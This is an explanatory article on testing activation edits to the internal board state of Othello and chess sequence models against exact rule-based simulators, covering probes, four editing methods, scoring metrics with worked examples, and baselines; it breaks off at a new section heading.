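# Testing edits to a sequence model's internal world state against a ground-truth simulator

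## Internal world states, probes and activation edits

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text, the next move of a game or the next frame of a video. It is trained only on the sequences. Lists of game moves, for example, don't include the board positions, but a network that continues such lists well may keep a record of the board in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To test for such a record, researchers alter the activations to represent a slightly different board, let the network finish its computation, and compare its predictions with the moves the rules allow on the altered board.

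In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this test that several later studies follow. Their model had learned to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever receiving a picture or description of a board. In one case, the moves so far leave a white disc on E6. The researchers changed the activations so that E6 registered as black, left the list of moves unchanged, and checked which moves the model then predicted. If the model uses an internal board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the recoloured board. If it uses something else, such as statistics about which moves tend to follow which, there is no reason to expect those predictions.

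### Othello and next-move prediction

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, two of each colour, and black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. Players pass only when they have no legal move, and the game ends when neither can move.

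Suppose black is to move and, in row 6, D6 is empty, E6 is white, F6 is black, G6 is white and H6 is empty. Black may play D6, which encloses E6, or H6, which encloses G6. In column E, E7 is white and E8 is empty, and black cannot play E8. Changing E6 to black makes D6 illegal, unless playing there encloses white discs along another line. The change also makes E8 legal, because E7 now lies between E8 and the black disc on E6. H6 stays legal.

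The world state consists of the contents of all the squares and whose turn it is. It determines what can happen next, regardless of the order of moves that led to it. A ground-truth simulator is a program that applies the rules exactly and lists the legal moves for any world state.

The model's task is next-token prediction. Its input is the list of moves so far, with one token per move. The vocabulary has sixty tokens, one for every square except the four central ones, which are never empty. The model outputs a probability for each token. Li and colleagues trained one model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) point out in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* that the best possible prediction for such games gives every legal move the same probability and every other move zero. Anyone with a simulator can therefore check the model's output square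 by square.

It is easy to tell from the move list whether a square is occupied, because you only need to check whether its token has appeared. The square's colour is hard to work out because it depends on every later move that may have flipped it, and a single move can flip discs at the far end of a line.

### Layers and the residual stream

The Othello model is a small transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For every position in the move list it holds a vector of 512 numbers, and eight layers work on these vectors in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions. With h for the vectors that enter the layer,

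h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn, the attention step, brings in information from other positions, but only those of earlier moves. MLP, a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into scores for the sixty tokens, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

The running sum h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. A change at one layer therefore reaches all the layers after it, which makes the residual stream a natural place to intervene.

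Later layers can undo an edit. If a researcher edits only the vector at the last position, attention in the next layer still reads the vectors at earlier positions, which carry information about the original board. Li and colleagues found that the layer after an edit sometimes restored the disc's old colour, so they repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

The colour of E6 may correspond to a direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular weighted combination of all 512 coordinates. No operation in the residual stream treats the coordinates individually, so there is no reason for the colour to sit in a single one. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues report good evidence for it in many cases and a growing list of exceptions.

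### Probes

To find out where a model represents a world variable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the variable from the model's activations. They run the model on many games, record the residual-stream vector x at some layer, have the simulator compute the true board at each move, and fit the probe to these pairs. The model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe for one Othello square computes softmax(Wx), where W has one row of weights for each of the square's three possible contents. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

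The choice of labels can decide whether a linear probe works. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and used nonlinear probes after linear ones did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move, and linear probes then recovered the board from the same model almost perfectly. The model predicts moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc swaps the two sides' legal moves, so a relative description lets the model use one rule for both. Under the absolute labels, the direction for "black" reverses every turn, so no fixed set of linear weights can follow it.

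Probes are kept small because a large enough network could read the raw move list from the activations and work out the board by itself. The probe's accuracy would then reflect its own computation rather than the model's. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda) uses this extreme case to show how a probe can mislead. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) includes the restriction in its definition of a world model, which requires a simple function from the activations to the world state. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute that state from the input alone. Studies check this by fitting the same probes to the raw input and to a network with random weights.

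### Why a readable state need not be a used one

A variable is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's activations, but the layers that produce the model's prediction may not use it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) counts this among the main limitations of probing.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help, since it never varied. They then probed the networks for tense on both past- and present-tense sentences. For the simplest network the probe was right 82.2% of the time, against 82.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses; guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained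 word vectors the networks started with. But in a synthetic version of the experiment, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it appeared in the data as random noise.

Larger language models show the same separation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. The study splits the activations into component features and ranks them twice, by how strongly the probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Switching off features in both rankings flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that only the probe relied on and 1% for a random set.

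A network can carry information it does not use. The variable may be a by-product of another computation, or it may correlate with a quantity the network does use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

One such intervention deletes the variable from the activations and measures how much the model's performance falls. This can show that the model needs the variable, but not how the model uses it. Replacing the variable's value with a different one is more informative. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, explain the logic for sentence structure. The probe and the later layers of the model each use some features of the activations, and these two sets of features may not overlap. An edit that changes the probe's reading changes features in the first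 set. If the model's output changes to match, the sets overlap. If only the reading changes, the probe has picked up something that the model doesn't use.

Each test sentence had two possible structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", for example, "was" fits one structure and "were" fits the other. In a version of the language model BERT trained to fill in missing words, edits to the encoded structure shifted the predicted word. Probes also read the structure with high accuracy from a version trained further to answer questions, but edits gave no evidence that this version used it.

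Researchers now call this procedure causal probing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses the term for altering a property through a probe and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. Brodjian and colleagues call a variable editable, as distinct from decodable, if writing a new value into the activations makes the next prediction follow from the changed world state (the target state). A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it may mean that the model does not use the variable, or only that the probe's directions are the wrong ones for changing it.

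### Four ways to write a state

The following four methods change activations while the model runs, without changing its input or weights. They all learn from pairs of an activation vector x and the world state at that moment, and none trains on the predictions that an edit should produce. Below, t is the target state.

Gradient steps reverse the roles of ordinary probe training. To train a probe p, one adjusts its weights until its reading of x matches the true state. For an edit, the probe stays fixed and x moves until the reading matches the target:

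x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), t)/∂x.

L is the probe's loss, the penalty for giving the target state a low probability, and α is the size of each step. Tucker and colleagues used this method on BERT, and Li and colleagues applied it to Othello. It works with any differentiable probe, including nonlinear ones. The target covers the whole board, so the loss also penalises changes to squares that should stay as they are; Brodjian and colleagues give those squares a fifth of the weight. The drawback is that gradient descent can find an x from which the probe predicts the target state but which resembles nothing the model would compute by itself, much as tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Nanda was suspicious of the technique for this reason, but still took the edited model's legal moves as strong evidence, because a vector that merely fooled the probe would be unlikely to lead the later layers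 to the correct moves.

With a linear probe a single addition can do the job:

x′ = x + αd.

Here d is the probe's direction for the desired content, for instance "E6 holds one of my discs", and α sets how far to move the activation along it. Nanda and colleagues added such a vector at every layer. The same method removes a disc if d is the direction for "empty". The researcher has to find a suitable α by trial and error, and the edit may disturb other variables. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form, a sum of several such terms along orthogonal directions, in which each coefficient changes only one feature, but a trained probe's directions are not guaranteed to be orthogonal.

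Adding one variable's probe direction to an activation can also change the probe's reading of another variable. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, and the probe reads the first variable as x₁ and the second as x₁ + x₂. Both readings start at 0, and the edit should raise the first to 1 while keeping the second at 0. Adding the first variable's direction, (1, 0), changes both readings to 1. Adding (1, −1) instead changes only the first.

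The pseudoinverse finds that vector in general. For a linear probe with reading Wx + b, the edit is

x′ = x + αW⁺(t − (Wx + b)).

The term in brackets is the difference between the target and the probe's current output, and the pseudoinverse W⁺ converts it into the shortest change in x that produces that difference. With α = 1, the probe's output after the edit equals the target, provided that some x gives that output. W⁺ amplifies changes along directions that only weakly affect the probe's output, which can cause numerical problems. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses a related formula to edit facts in language models and drops the weakest directions before inverting.

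These three methods assume that the direction a probe uses to read a variable is also the right direction for editing it. Brodjian and colleagues note that a probe's weights need not point the way the activations move when the world state changes. One remedy is to measure that movement directly by regressing the activations on the state. For a variable with two values, this gives the difference between the average activations for each value, and one can add that difference in place of d.

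The fourth method goes further and needs no probe. An inverse map g is a small network that learns to predict the activation vector from the world state, and the edit overwrites the old vector with its output:

x′ = g(t).

The output of g replaces the old x entirely, so anything x held beyond the world state, such as traces of move order, is lost, and the remaining layers must predict from g's output. A successful probe edit suggests that the probe found a variable the model uses, while a successful inverse map shows that one can drive the model from the world state, even if the model stores that state in a form no probe direction captures. Brodjian and colleagues run both tests on the same models, so where a probe edit fails, they can check whether the model still responds to a state written by the inverse map.

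### What a simulator adds

Researchers often edit the activations of language models without a simulator. In a typical steering test, they add a direction associated with a behavior, such as refusing requests, and check whether the model refuses more often. The test can show that the output shifted the right way but not that it is correct, because nobody can say exactly what a model with that much more "refusal" should write, or which parts of its answer should have stayed the same.

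A simulator gives an exact answer for every prediction. After E6 is recoloured, it determines whether a move to each of the sixty squares is legal, and these answers are the edit's implied predictions. Some moves should appear, some should vanish and some should stay. If an edit added E8 to the model's predicted moves but also removed H6, it would look successful if only E8 were checked. Comparing every square with the simulator would reveal the loss of H6 as a side effect.

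Another common technique copies activations from a second input. In an example from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, a language model predicts that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens plays the guitar. Replacing the model's internal representation of Davis with that of Stevens should change its answer for Davis to the guitar. This test compares the edited model's output with the model's own output on the second input. Methods that search for the part of the activations where such swaps succeed use the same comparison.

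Copying inserts activations that the model really produces, but it needs an input that leads to the target state. Many edited boards have no such input, because recolouring one disc can yield a position that no legal game reaches. The simulator can still list the legal moves there, since it works from the board and not from the history. A copied vector also carries over anything else specific to the second input, and the reference includes the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong about what can follow a position, a perfect copy reproduces the mistake and counts as a success, whereas a simulator would mark it as an error. The simulator's stricter standard requires a model that predicts well before it is edited. Li and colleagues checked this first and found that the top prediction of their model trained on random games was illegal in only 0.01% of cases.

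## What the simulator predicts after an edit, and how the match is scored

A list of moves can lead to a prediction by two routes. In the simulator, a researcher plays through the moves, changes the board and reads off the legal moves. In the model, the early layers process the same moves, the researcher edits the activations, and the remaining layers compute a probability for each square. An ideal edit makes both routes end in the same prediction. With z for the activations before the edit, E for the edit, f₂ for the remaining layers and s* for the target state, the ideal is

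f₂(E(z)) = P(next move | s*),

where P is the simulator's exact distribution. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sums up earlier work on the Othello model as a two-step procedure: the model updates its internal board, then uses that board to predict legal moves. The equation tests the second step, with a board that the researcher supplies.

At the start of a game, for example, white has discs on D4 and E5, and black has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays D3, which encloses the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White now has one disc, on E5, and may play C3, C5 or E3, each of which encloses one black disc between the new disc and E5.

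Recolouring D4 white, with everything else unchanged, makes C3 illegal because the disc between C3 and E5 is no longer black. C5 and E3 stay legal. D2, D6 and F4 become legal because a move to any of them encloses a black disc between that square and the white disc on D4.

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | gained | | |
| 3 | lost | black | kept | |
| 4 | | black → white | black | gained |
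| 5 | kept | black | white | |
| 6 | | gained | | |

In the training games every legal move is equally likely, so the exact prediction is 1/3 for each of the three legal moves before the edit and 1/5 for each of the five after it. The predictions cover all sixty tokens, of which four change legality, two stay legal and fifty-four stay illegal. The probabilities of the two that stay legal, C5 and E3, should also change, from 0.33 to 0.20, because the total probability is divided among more moves.

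### Fixing the target state

The simulator can make a prediction only once the researcher has fully specified the target state. It stores basic variables and derives others from them. In Othello, the contents of the squares and the player to move are basic, while the number of black discs and the set of legal moves are derived. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game by a starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and a rule that gives the next board after a move. An edit to a basic variable replaces the current board and keeps both rules, and the simulator then recomputes whatever depends on the board. An edit to a derived variable does not determine a single prediction. For instance, many boards give white exactly four legal moves, but which four moves are legal varies between boards.

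The probe's labels also affect what an edit keeps fixed. If a probe labels discs as mine or yours, an edit that changes the player to move can either keep the disc colours and reverse every label, or keep the labels and recolour every disc. These two edits have different target states.

The prediction also depends on when the change happens. D4 was white until black played D3. If "D4 is white" refers to the board before that move, the edit has no effect, because the simulator replays D3 and D4 turns black. White's moves are still C3, C5 and E3. If it refers to the board after the move, white has the five moves worked out above. The Othello studies change the current board, after the last move in the list. The board then no longer matches the list, since D3 should have turned D4 black, but the legal moves depend only on the board.

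Chess is less convenient, because the positions of the pieces do not determine which moves are legal. A player may castle only if the king and that rook have never moved, and a pawn may capture another en passant only immediately after that pawn advances two squares. A chess simulator therefore stores castling rights and any available en passant capture alongside the pieces, and an edit must set these too. If a rook has left H1 and an edit puts it back, the researcher has to choose whether White may castle with it, since the simulator can work with either choice. Deleting pieces raises this issue less often, but deleting a rook from H1 must also remove the right to castle with it, and deleting a pawn that has just advanced two squares must remove the chance to capture it en passant.

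A model might also keep traces of the history that the rules don't require. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) tested this in a chess model. The team took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended in the same arrangement of pieces, and kept the groups with at least ten members. At every layer, activations from the same group pointed in more similar directions than activations from the full set of sequences. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 standard deviation in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the late ones. Davis and colleagues conclude that the model's representation does not depend on the path to a position, so one edit should work wherever the position occurs. But the test shows only that activations for the same position resemble each other more than activations for unrelated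 positions do, and they could still carry a lot of information about the history. Positions that occur ten times in such a sample are also likely to be common openings, where the sequences share more than the final arrangement of pieces.

No game can reach the recoloured board in the Othello example, which has three black discs and two white. When there are five discs on the board, black has made one move, and that move always flips one white disc, leaving four black and one white. The simulator can still list the legal moves from the recoloured board.

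It is less obvious that the model should agree with the simulator on an unreachable board. Training never penalised wrong predictions for such boards, so a model could predict perfectly in every real game and still make any prediction here. If its predictions do match the simulator's, that is good evidence that the later layers apply something like the legality rule to whatever board they are given. A mismatch is weaker evidence against an internal board, since the model may use one that works only for positions that occur. In their 2025 definition of a world model, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing causal claims on activations that no input produces, for much the same reason.

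Li and colleagues used separate sets of 1,000 test cases each for positions that legal play can reach and positions that it cannot. Brodjian and colleagues recoloured one disc after twenty moves and searched exhaustively for a game that ends on the resulting board with the same player to move. Of 1,000 boards in standard Othello, 441 were reachable, 555 were not, and the search ran out of budget on the other four.

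### Where the edit has to reach

The equation at the start treats z as everything the later layers receive. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require this, so z has to be a cut-off, meaning a set of activations that every path from input to output passes through. If a path bypasses z, the original state can reach the output unedited.

In a transformer, the natural cut-off is the whole row of vectors at one layer, one for each position in the move list. Othello edits usually change only the last vector, so later layers can undo them. Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the edit at several layers, which amounts to a partial edit at several cut-offs. The 2025 paper suggests that a method for editing a full row at a single layer might work better.

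After the last layer, the output depends only on the final vector, so other activations can't undo an edit to it. But an edit there comes too late, because the model has already computed which moves to predict, and no layers remain to work out that a white disc on D4 makes D2 a legal move. An edit has to come early enough for the model to compute its consequences, and it has to cover enough of the activations that the model can't recover the old board from the rest.

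The same paper calls a world model causally complete if it determines the entire output, and distinguishes this from the weaker claim that it determines one aspect of the output, such as whether the predicted move is legal. Causal completeness is the right standard for a model trained on random Othello games, because the board and the player to move fix the exact distribution of next moves. They don't fix it for a model trained on human chess games, because which legal move a person is likely to choose also depends on skill and habit. For chess, a rule-based simulator can only supply the list of legal moves.

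The idea that editing and predicting should agree across two systems comes from a more general theory. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe when a simple causal model M* is a faithful summary of a detailed one, M. They require

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I)).

Here I is an intervention on the detailed model, ω(I) is the matching intervention on the simple one, Solve gives the resulting values of the variables, and τ translates detailed values into simple ones. If M is the network and M* is the simulator, I is the activation edit and ω(I) is the recolouring of D4. A trained network can't be expected to satisfy the equality exactly, so the theory also has a graded version, which requires a measure of similarity, a distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the mean. In an editing benchmark, these are the score, the set of test cases and the method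 of averaging. Brodjian and colleagues note that causal abstraction usually treats the simple model as a hypothesis about how the network computes, whereas they want to know whether a simulator's state can drive the network, however the network works internally.

In the theory, setting two different variables gives the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice leaves only the second value. Adding a probe direction to the activations breaks the second rule, because the direction for "white" is still there after the one for "black" is added. A pseudoinverse edit with α = 1 satisfies it if the probe can reach both targets, because the second edit cancels the first.

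### Scoring one edited output

Suppose an edit of D4 gives C3 a probability of 0.10, C5 and E3 0.20 each, D2 and D6 0.25 each, and F4 and all other squares 0. The correct probability is 0.20 for each of C5, E3, D2, D6 and F4. For comparison, assume the unedited model is perfect on the original board and gives 1/3 to each of C3, C5 and E3.

To count top-N errors, Li and colleagues take the model's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the target board, and add up the false positives and false negatives. Here N is 5, and the top five moves are D2, D6, C5, E3 and C3. C3 is illegal and the legal move F4 is missing, which makes 2 errors. Checking only the most probable move would be too lenient, because the edits in their benchmark changed the legality of just 2.12 squares on average, so that move was often legal on both the original and target boards.

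The unedited model's top five are its three predicted moves and two squares with almost no probability. If neither of those two squares is newly legal, the model makes six errors, three false positives and three false negatives.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted moves that are legal, and recall, the share of legal moves that the model predicts. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. The edited output scores 8 / (8 + 1 + 1) = 0.80, and the unedited one 4 / (4 + 3 + 3) = 0.40. When the top N moves are the predicted set, F1 equals 1 minus the number of errors divided by 2N, so it differs from the error count only by adjusting for the number of legal moves.

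Davis and colleagues measure **legal probability mass**, the total probability the model gives to legal options on the target board. The edited output has 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.90. The unedited output already has 0.67, because C5 and E3 are legal on both boards. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, estimates the same quantity for complete chess moves by sampling five moves from the model in each position and reporting the share that are legal.

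**KL divergence.** This compares the whole predicted distribution q with the correct one p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(m) ln(p(m) / q(m)),

summed over the moves m that p allows. It is 0 for a perfect match. The edited output gives F4 no probability at all, and since F4 is legal the result is infinite. Swapping p and q would not help, because the reversed formula is infinite as soon as an illegal move such as C3 has any probability.

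A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so real scores are finite, but they depend heavily on very small numbers. If the model moved 0.001 from C3 to F4, the divergence would be 0.97. If it moved 0.01, it would be 0.51. Chawla and colleagues rescale the divergence so that a perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess over all possible moves scores 0:

α = 1 − KL(p ‖ q) / KL(p ‖ uniform).

With sixty tokens and five legal moves, the denominator is ln(60/5) = 2.48. The two outputs score 0.61 and 0.79, although they differ by less than one percentage point of probability.

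**Edit Index.** Brodjian and colleagues use two scores. The first covers only the squares whose legality changes, here C3, D2, D6 and F4. It compares the edited output's distance from the new correct answer, d_edit, with its distance from the old one, d_uned. Both are root-mean-square errors:

Edit Index = (d_uned − d_edit) / (d_uned + d_edit).

The new answer for the four squares is 0, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The edited output misses these by 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, so

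d_edit = √((0.0100 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0400) / 4) = 0.117.

The old answer is 0.333, 0, 0 and 0. The output differs from these values by 0.233, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so d_uned = 0.212. The Edit Index is (0.212 − 0.117) / (0.212 + 0.117) = +0.29. The index ranges from −1, when the output matches the old answer, to +1, when it matches the new one.

**Edit Fidelity.** The second score covers every square and measures how far the edit reduces the total error:

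Edit Fidelity = 1 − RMSE(edited output, new answer) / RMSE(unedited output, new answer).

The edited output is exactly right on C5 and E3, and its squared errors on the other squares add up to 0.055. The squared errors of the unedited output add up to 0.267. The number of board squares cancels, so the score is 1 − √(0.055 / 0.267) = 0.55. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no improvement on the unedited output, and a negative score means the edit made the prediction worse.

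Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful when its average Edit Index reaches +0.4 and its average Edit Fidelity reaches 0.25. The first threshold requires the prediction on the changed squares to be more than twice as close to the new answer as to the old one. The example falls short of that standard, even though 90% of its probability is on legal moves.

### Where the scores disagree

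Three more outputs for the same edit show how much the result depends on the choice of score. The first misses F4 and gives 0.25 to each of the other four legal moves. The second keeps C3 at 0.20 and gives 0.12 to F4 and 0.17 to each of the other four legal moves. The third drops C3 but adds none of the new moves, leaving C5 and E3 with 0.50 each.

| Output | Top-N errors | F1 | Legal mass | KL | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
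|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6 | 0.40 | 0.67 | infinite | −1.00 | 0 |
| Worked example | 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | infinite | +0.29 | 0.55 |
| Misses F4 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | infinite | +0.39 | 0.57 |
| Keeps C3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.23 | +0.15 | 0.57 |
| Drops C3, adds nothing | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | infinite | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The error counts assume that when squares with no probability have to fill the top five, none of them is newly legal.

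The top-N count is the same for the output that misses F4 and the one that keeps C3, because N is set to the true number of legal moves. The predicted set and the legal set are then the same size, so every illegal move in the top N pushes out a legal one, and false positives always equal false negatives. An error count of 2 may mean that the model still predicts an old move, misses a new one, or both. Edit Fidelity is also the same for both outputs, since their squared errors happen to have the same total. Of the remaining scores, legal mass and the Edit Index are better for the output that misses F4, while KL divergence is much better for the one that keeps C3, because that output gives every legal move a reasonable probability.

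The count also doesn't measure how probable the moves are. In the output that misses F4, a probability of 0.0001 for F4 would reduce the errors from 2 to 0, as long as every illegal square had a lower probability.

Legal probability mass has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure whether the model predicts all the legal moves. The output in the last row scores 1.00 but contains none of the three moves that the white disc on D4 makes possible. The model has only stopped predicting C3, and anything that lowered the probability of that one move would have the same effect. This matters most when an edit opens up new moves. When an edit mainly removes moves, as deleting a chess piece often does, legal mass covers more of what should change, though deleting a piece can also clear the way for others.

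Karvonen scores each edited model on both the original board and the edited one. In the worked example, the legal mass is 0.50 on the original board and 0.90 on the target board, with C5 and E3 counted in both figures. It is clearer to split the probability by type of move. The model puts 0.10 on the lost move, 0.40 on the kept moves and 0.50 on the gained moves, where the correct values are 0, 0.40 and 0.60. Only a square-by-square comparison shows that the share that belongs on F4 is on D2 and D6 instead.

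The Edit Index misses changes outside the squares it covers. An edit could move D2, D6, F4 and C3 in the right direction while also making ten other illegal squares more probable. Edit Fidelity would capture those ten changes, so Brodjian and colleagues require both measures. Averages can also hide how errors are spread across edits. An average of one top-N error per case could mean that half the edits produce none and the other half produce two each.

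Most of these scores need an exact distribution, or at least a model that should rank every legal move above every illegal one, and human games provide neither. A strong chess model may give a legal but terrible move almost no probability, and counting that as an error would penalise the model for playing well. Legal mass can still be used for human games because it does not depend on how the model divides probability among the legal moves.

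### Edits with no effect on the next move

Some edits don't change the set of legal moves. For example, erasing the disc on D3 in the original position, where D4 is black, still leaves E5 as White's only disc and C3, C5 and E3 as the legal moves. The model should therefore make the same prediction whether or not the edit takes effect.

When an edit leaves the set of legal next moves unchanged, next-move scores cannot show whether the edit worked. The Edit Index is undefined because there are no changed squares to average over, and Edit Fidelity divides by zero if the unedited model is perfect. Top-N errors and legal mass can still be computed, but leaving the model unedited gets a perfect score. Brodjian and colleagues therefore exclude these cases from their tests.

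The difference can still appear one move later. If white plays C3, D4 turns white. Black can then play D3 on the edited board, where that square is empty, and enclose D4 against the black disc on D5, but can't do so on the original board because D3 is occupied. To test this edit, a researcher has to follow the game for another move with the edit still in place.

Leaving these cases out also means that an average score covers only edits to discs that matter for the next move, which may rarely include a disc deep inside a block of its own colour. The omitted cases can still be used to test for side effects, because no prediction should change and any change that an edit causes is an error.

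### Checking the edit inside the model

All the scores so far use the model's output. If the output is wrong, the edit may have failed to change the internal board, it may also have changed other squares, or the model may not use the part of the activations that the edit changed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* gives a way to check the first two possibilities by examining the edited activations before the rest of the model processes them.

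The check uses validation probes, which are separate from the probes that make the edit. Completeness measures whether the target variable now has its new value. If v is the validation probe's distribution over the values of the variable after the edit, and v* gives the intended value probability 1, then

completeness = 1 − TV(v, v*).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Selectivity measures whether another variable kept its reading. With u and u′ for the probe's distribution over that variable before and after the edit,

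selectivity = 1 − TV(u, u′) / m,

where m is the largest distance possible from u, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. The study averages selectivity over all the variables that should stay the same and combines the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean. Leaving the model alone gives perfect selectivity, but the harmonic mean prevents this from earning a high reliability.

Suppose that after the edit a validation probe reads D4 as white with probability 0.90, so completeness is 0.90. Suppose the reading for D5 also changes, from 0.98 black, 0.01 white and 0.01 empty to 0.78 black, 0.21 white and 0.01 empty. The total variation distance is 0.20 and m is 0.99, so selectivity for D5 is 0.80. If D5 were the only other square, reliability would be 0.85. The edit has mostly changed D4 to white but has also made the model's record of D5 less certain, which could explain a wrong probability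 for D6 or C5.

The other variables used to check selectivity must be ones that a correct edit leaves unchanged, such as the colour of D5. Whether D2 is a legal move should be left out, because a correct edit changes it. In an Othello model, this means checking the contents of the other squares and leaving out anything the model derives from them.

The study tested six editing methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [verb] the door". The target variable was the grammatical number of the subject (singular or plural), and the other variable was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb. The study used separate data for the two sets of probes so that an edit could not succeed merely by exploiting the quirks of one probe. It also balanced the data for the validation probes to make the two variables independent, because otherwise a probe for one noun could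 have relied partly on information about the other. The colours of nearby Othello discs pose the same problem, and balancing sixty-four squares would be much harder than balancing two nouns.

Stronger edits were more complete but less selective. At the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, a linear method that moves activations across the probe's decision boundary had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, while a single gradient step through a nonlinear probe had 0.89 and 0.40. In layers 1 to 9, however, gradient methods were more reliable than the linear one. No method did well at every layer, so a failed edit with one method at one layer is weak evidence about other methods or layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to larger models, including Llama 3 8B.

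An edit can score high on reliability without changing the model's prediction, because a validation probe can also read a feature that the later layers don't use. Brodjian and colleagues found such a case outside Othello, where an edit moved the probe's reading exactly to the target but hardly changed the prediction. Completeness and selectivity therefore help explain why an edit failed, but establishing that it succeeded requires comparing the model's prediction with the simulator's.

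### Baselines and edit strength

An edited model's score means little without the score of the same model before the edit. In the worked Othello example, the unedited model has a legal mass of 0.67. The chess models of Karvonen and of Davis and colleagues score about 0.41 without an edit, because they put about 59% of their probability on moves that the deletion makes illegal. A score of 0.70 would therefore be a large gain for the chess models and almost none in the Othello example. The no-edit baseline also varies with the number of moves that the two boards share. The Edit Index and Edit Fidelity include the comparison with this baseline, which makes their values easier to compare between worlds.

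A second baseline replaces the edit with a random vector of the same length to measure how much of the effect comes from size alone. In the chess model of Davis and colleagues, random vectors left the most probable move unchanged 98.75% of the time. This rules out size as the explanation, but the test is lenient because a random vector in the model's 768-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, and the later layers may be insensitive to most of that space. A harder test would use the probe direction for a different square or piece, which the model probably responds to. If recolouring D4 works only with the direction for D4, the effect is specific to that disc.

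Edits that overwrite the activations with an inverse map need another comparison, because the map might just reproduce activations from its training data. Brodjian and colleagues compare the map with the average activation of the ten training states closest to the target.

Every editing method also has settings, such as the size of the step and the layer where the edit begins. If a researcher tries many settings on the test cases and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. For example, if ten settings all have a true success rate of 60% and each is tried on its own set of 100 cases, the best score will average about 67%. This effect is smaller with more cases, or when all ten settings are tried on the same cases, since an easy set helps every setting.

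The choice can matter a good deal. Li and colleagues varied the weight that their gradient edit gives to keeping the other squares unchanged. Across ten weights from 0 to 0.9, the average number of errors on their reachable boards ranged from 0.19 at a weight of 0.3 to 0.77 at 0.2, with no clear trend. Since the pattern is so irregular, there is little reason to expect the best weight on these cases to be the best on new ones. They also compared starting layers on the benchmark itself and reported the best. The gap between their edited and unedited models is far too large to be explained by choosing settings this way, but the practice makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

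The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of edits and report the score on another. For their main results, Brodjian and colleagues choose settings on the same edits they report, but they reach the same conclusions when they choose settings on separate edits. Too little tuning has the opposite effect and lowers the score. Chawla and colleagues use a single edit strength throughout and describe it as not fully optimised, so their scores may understate how well the edits can work.

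## Changing one disc in Othello models

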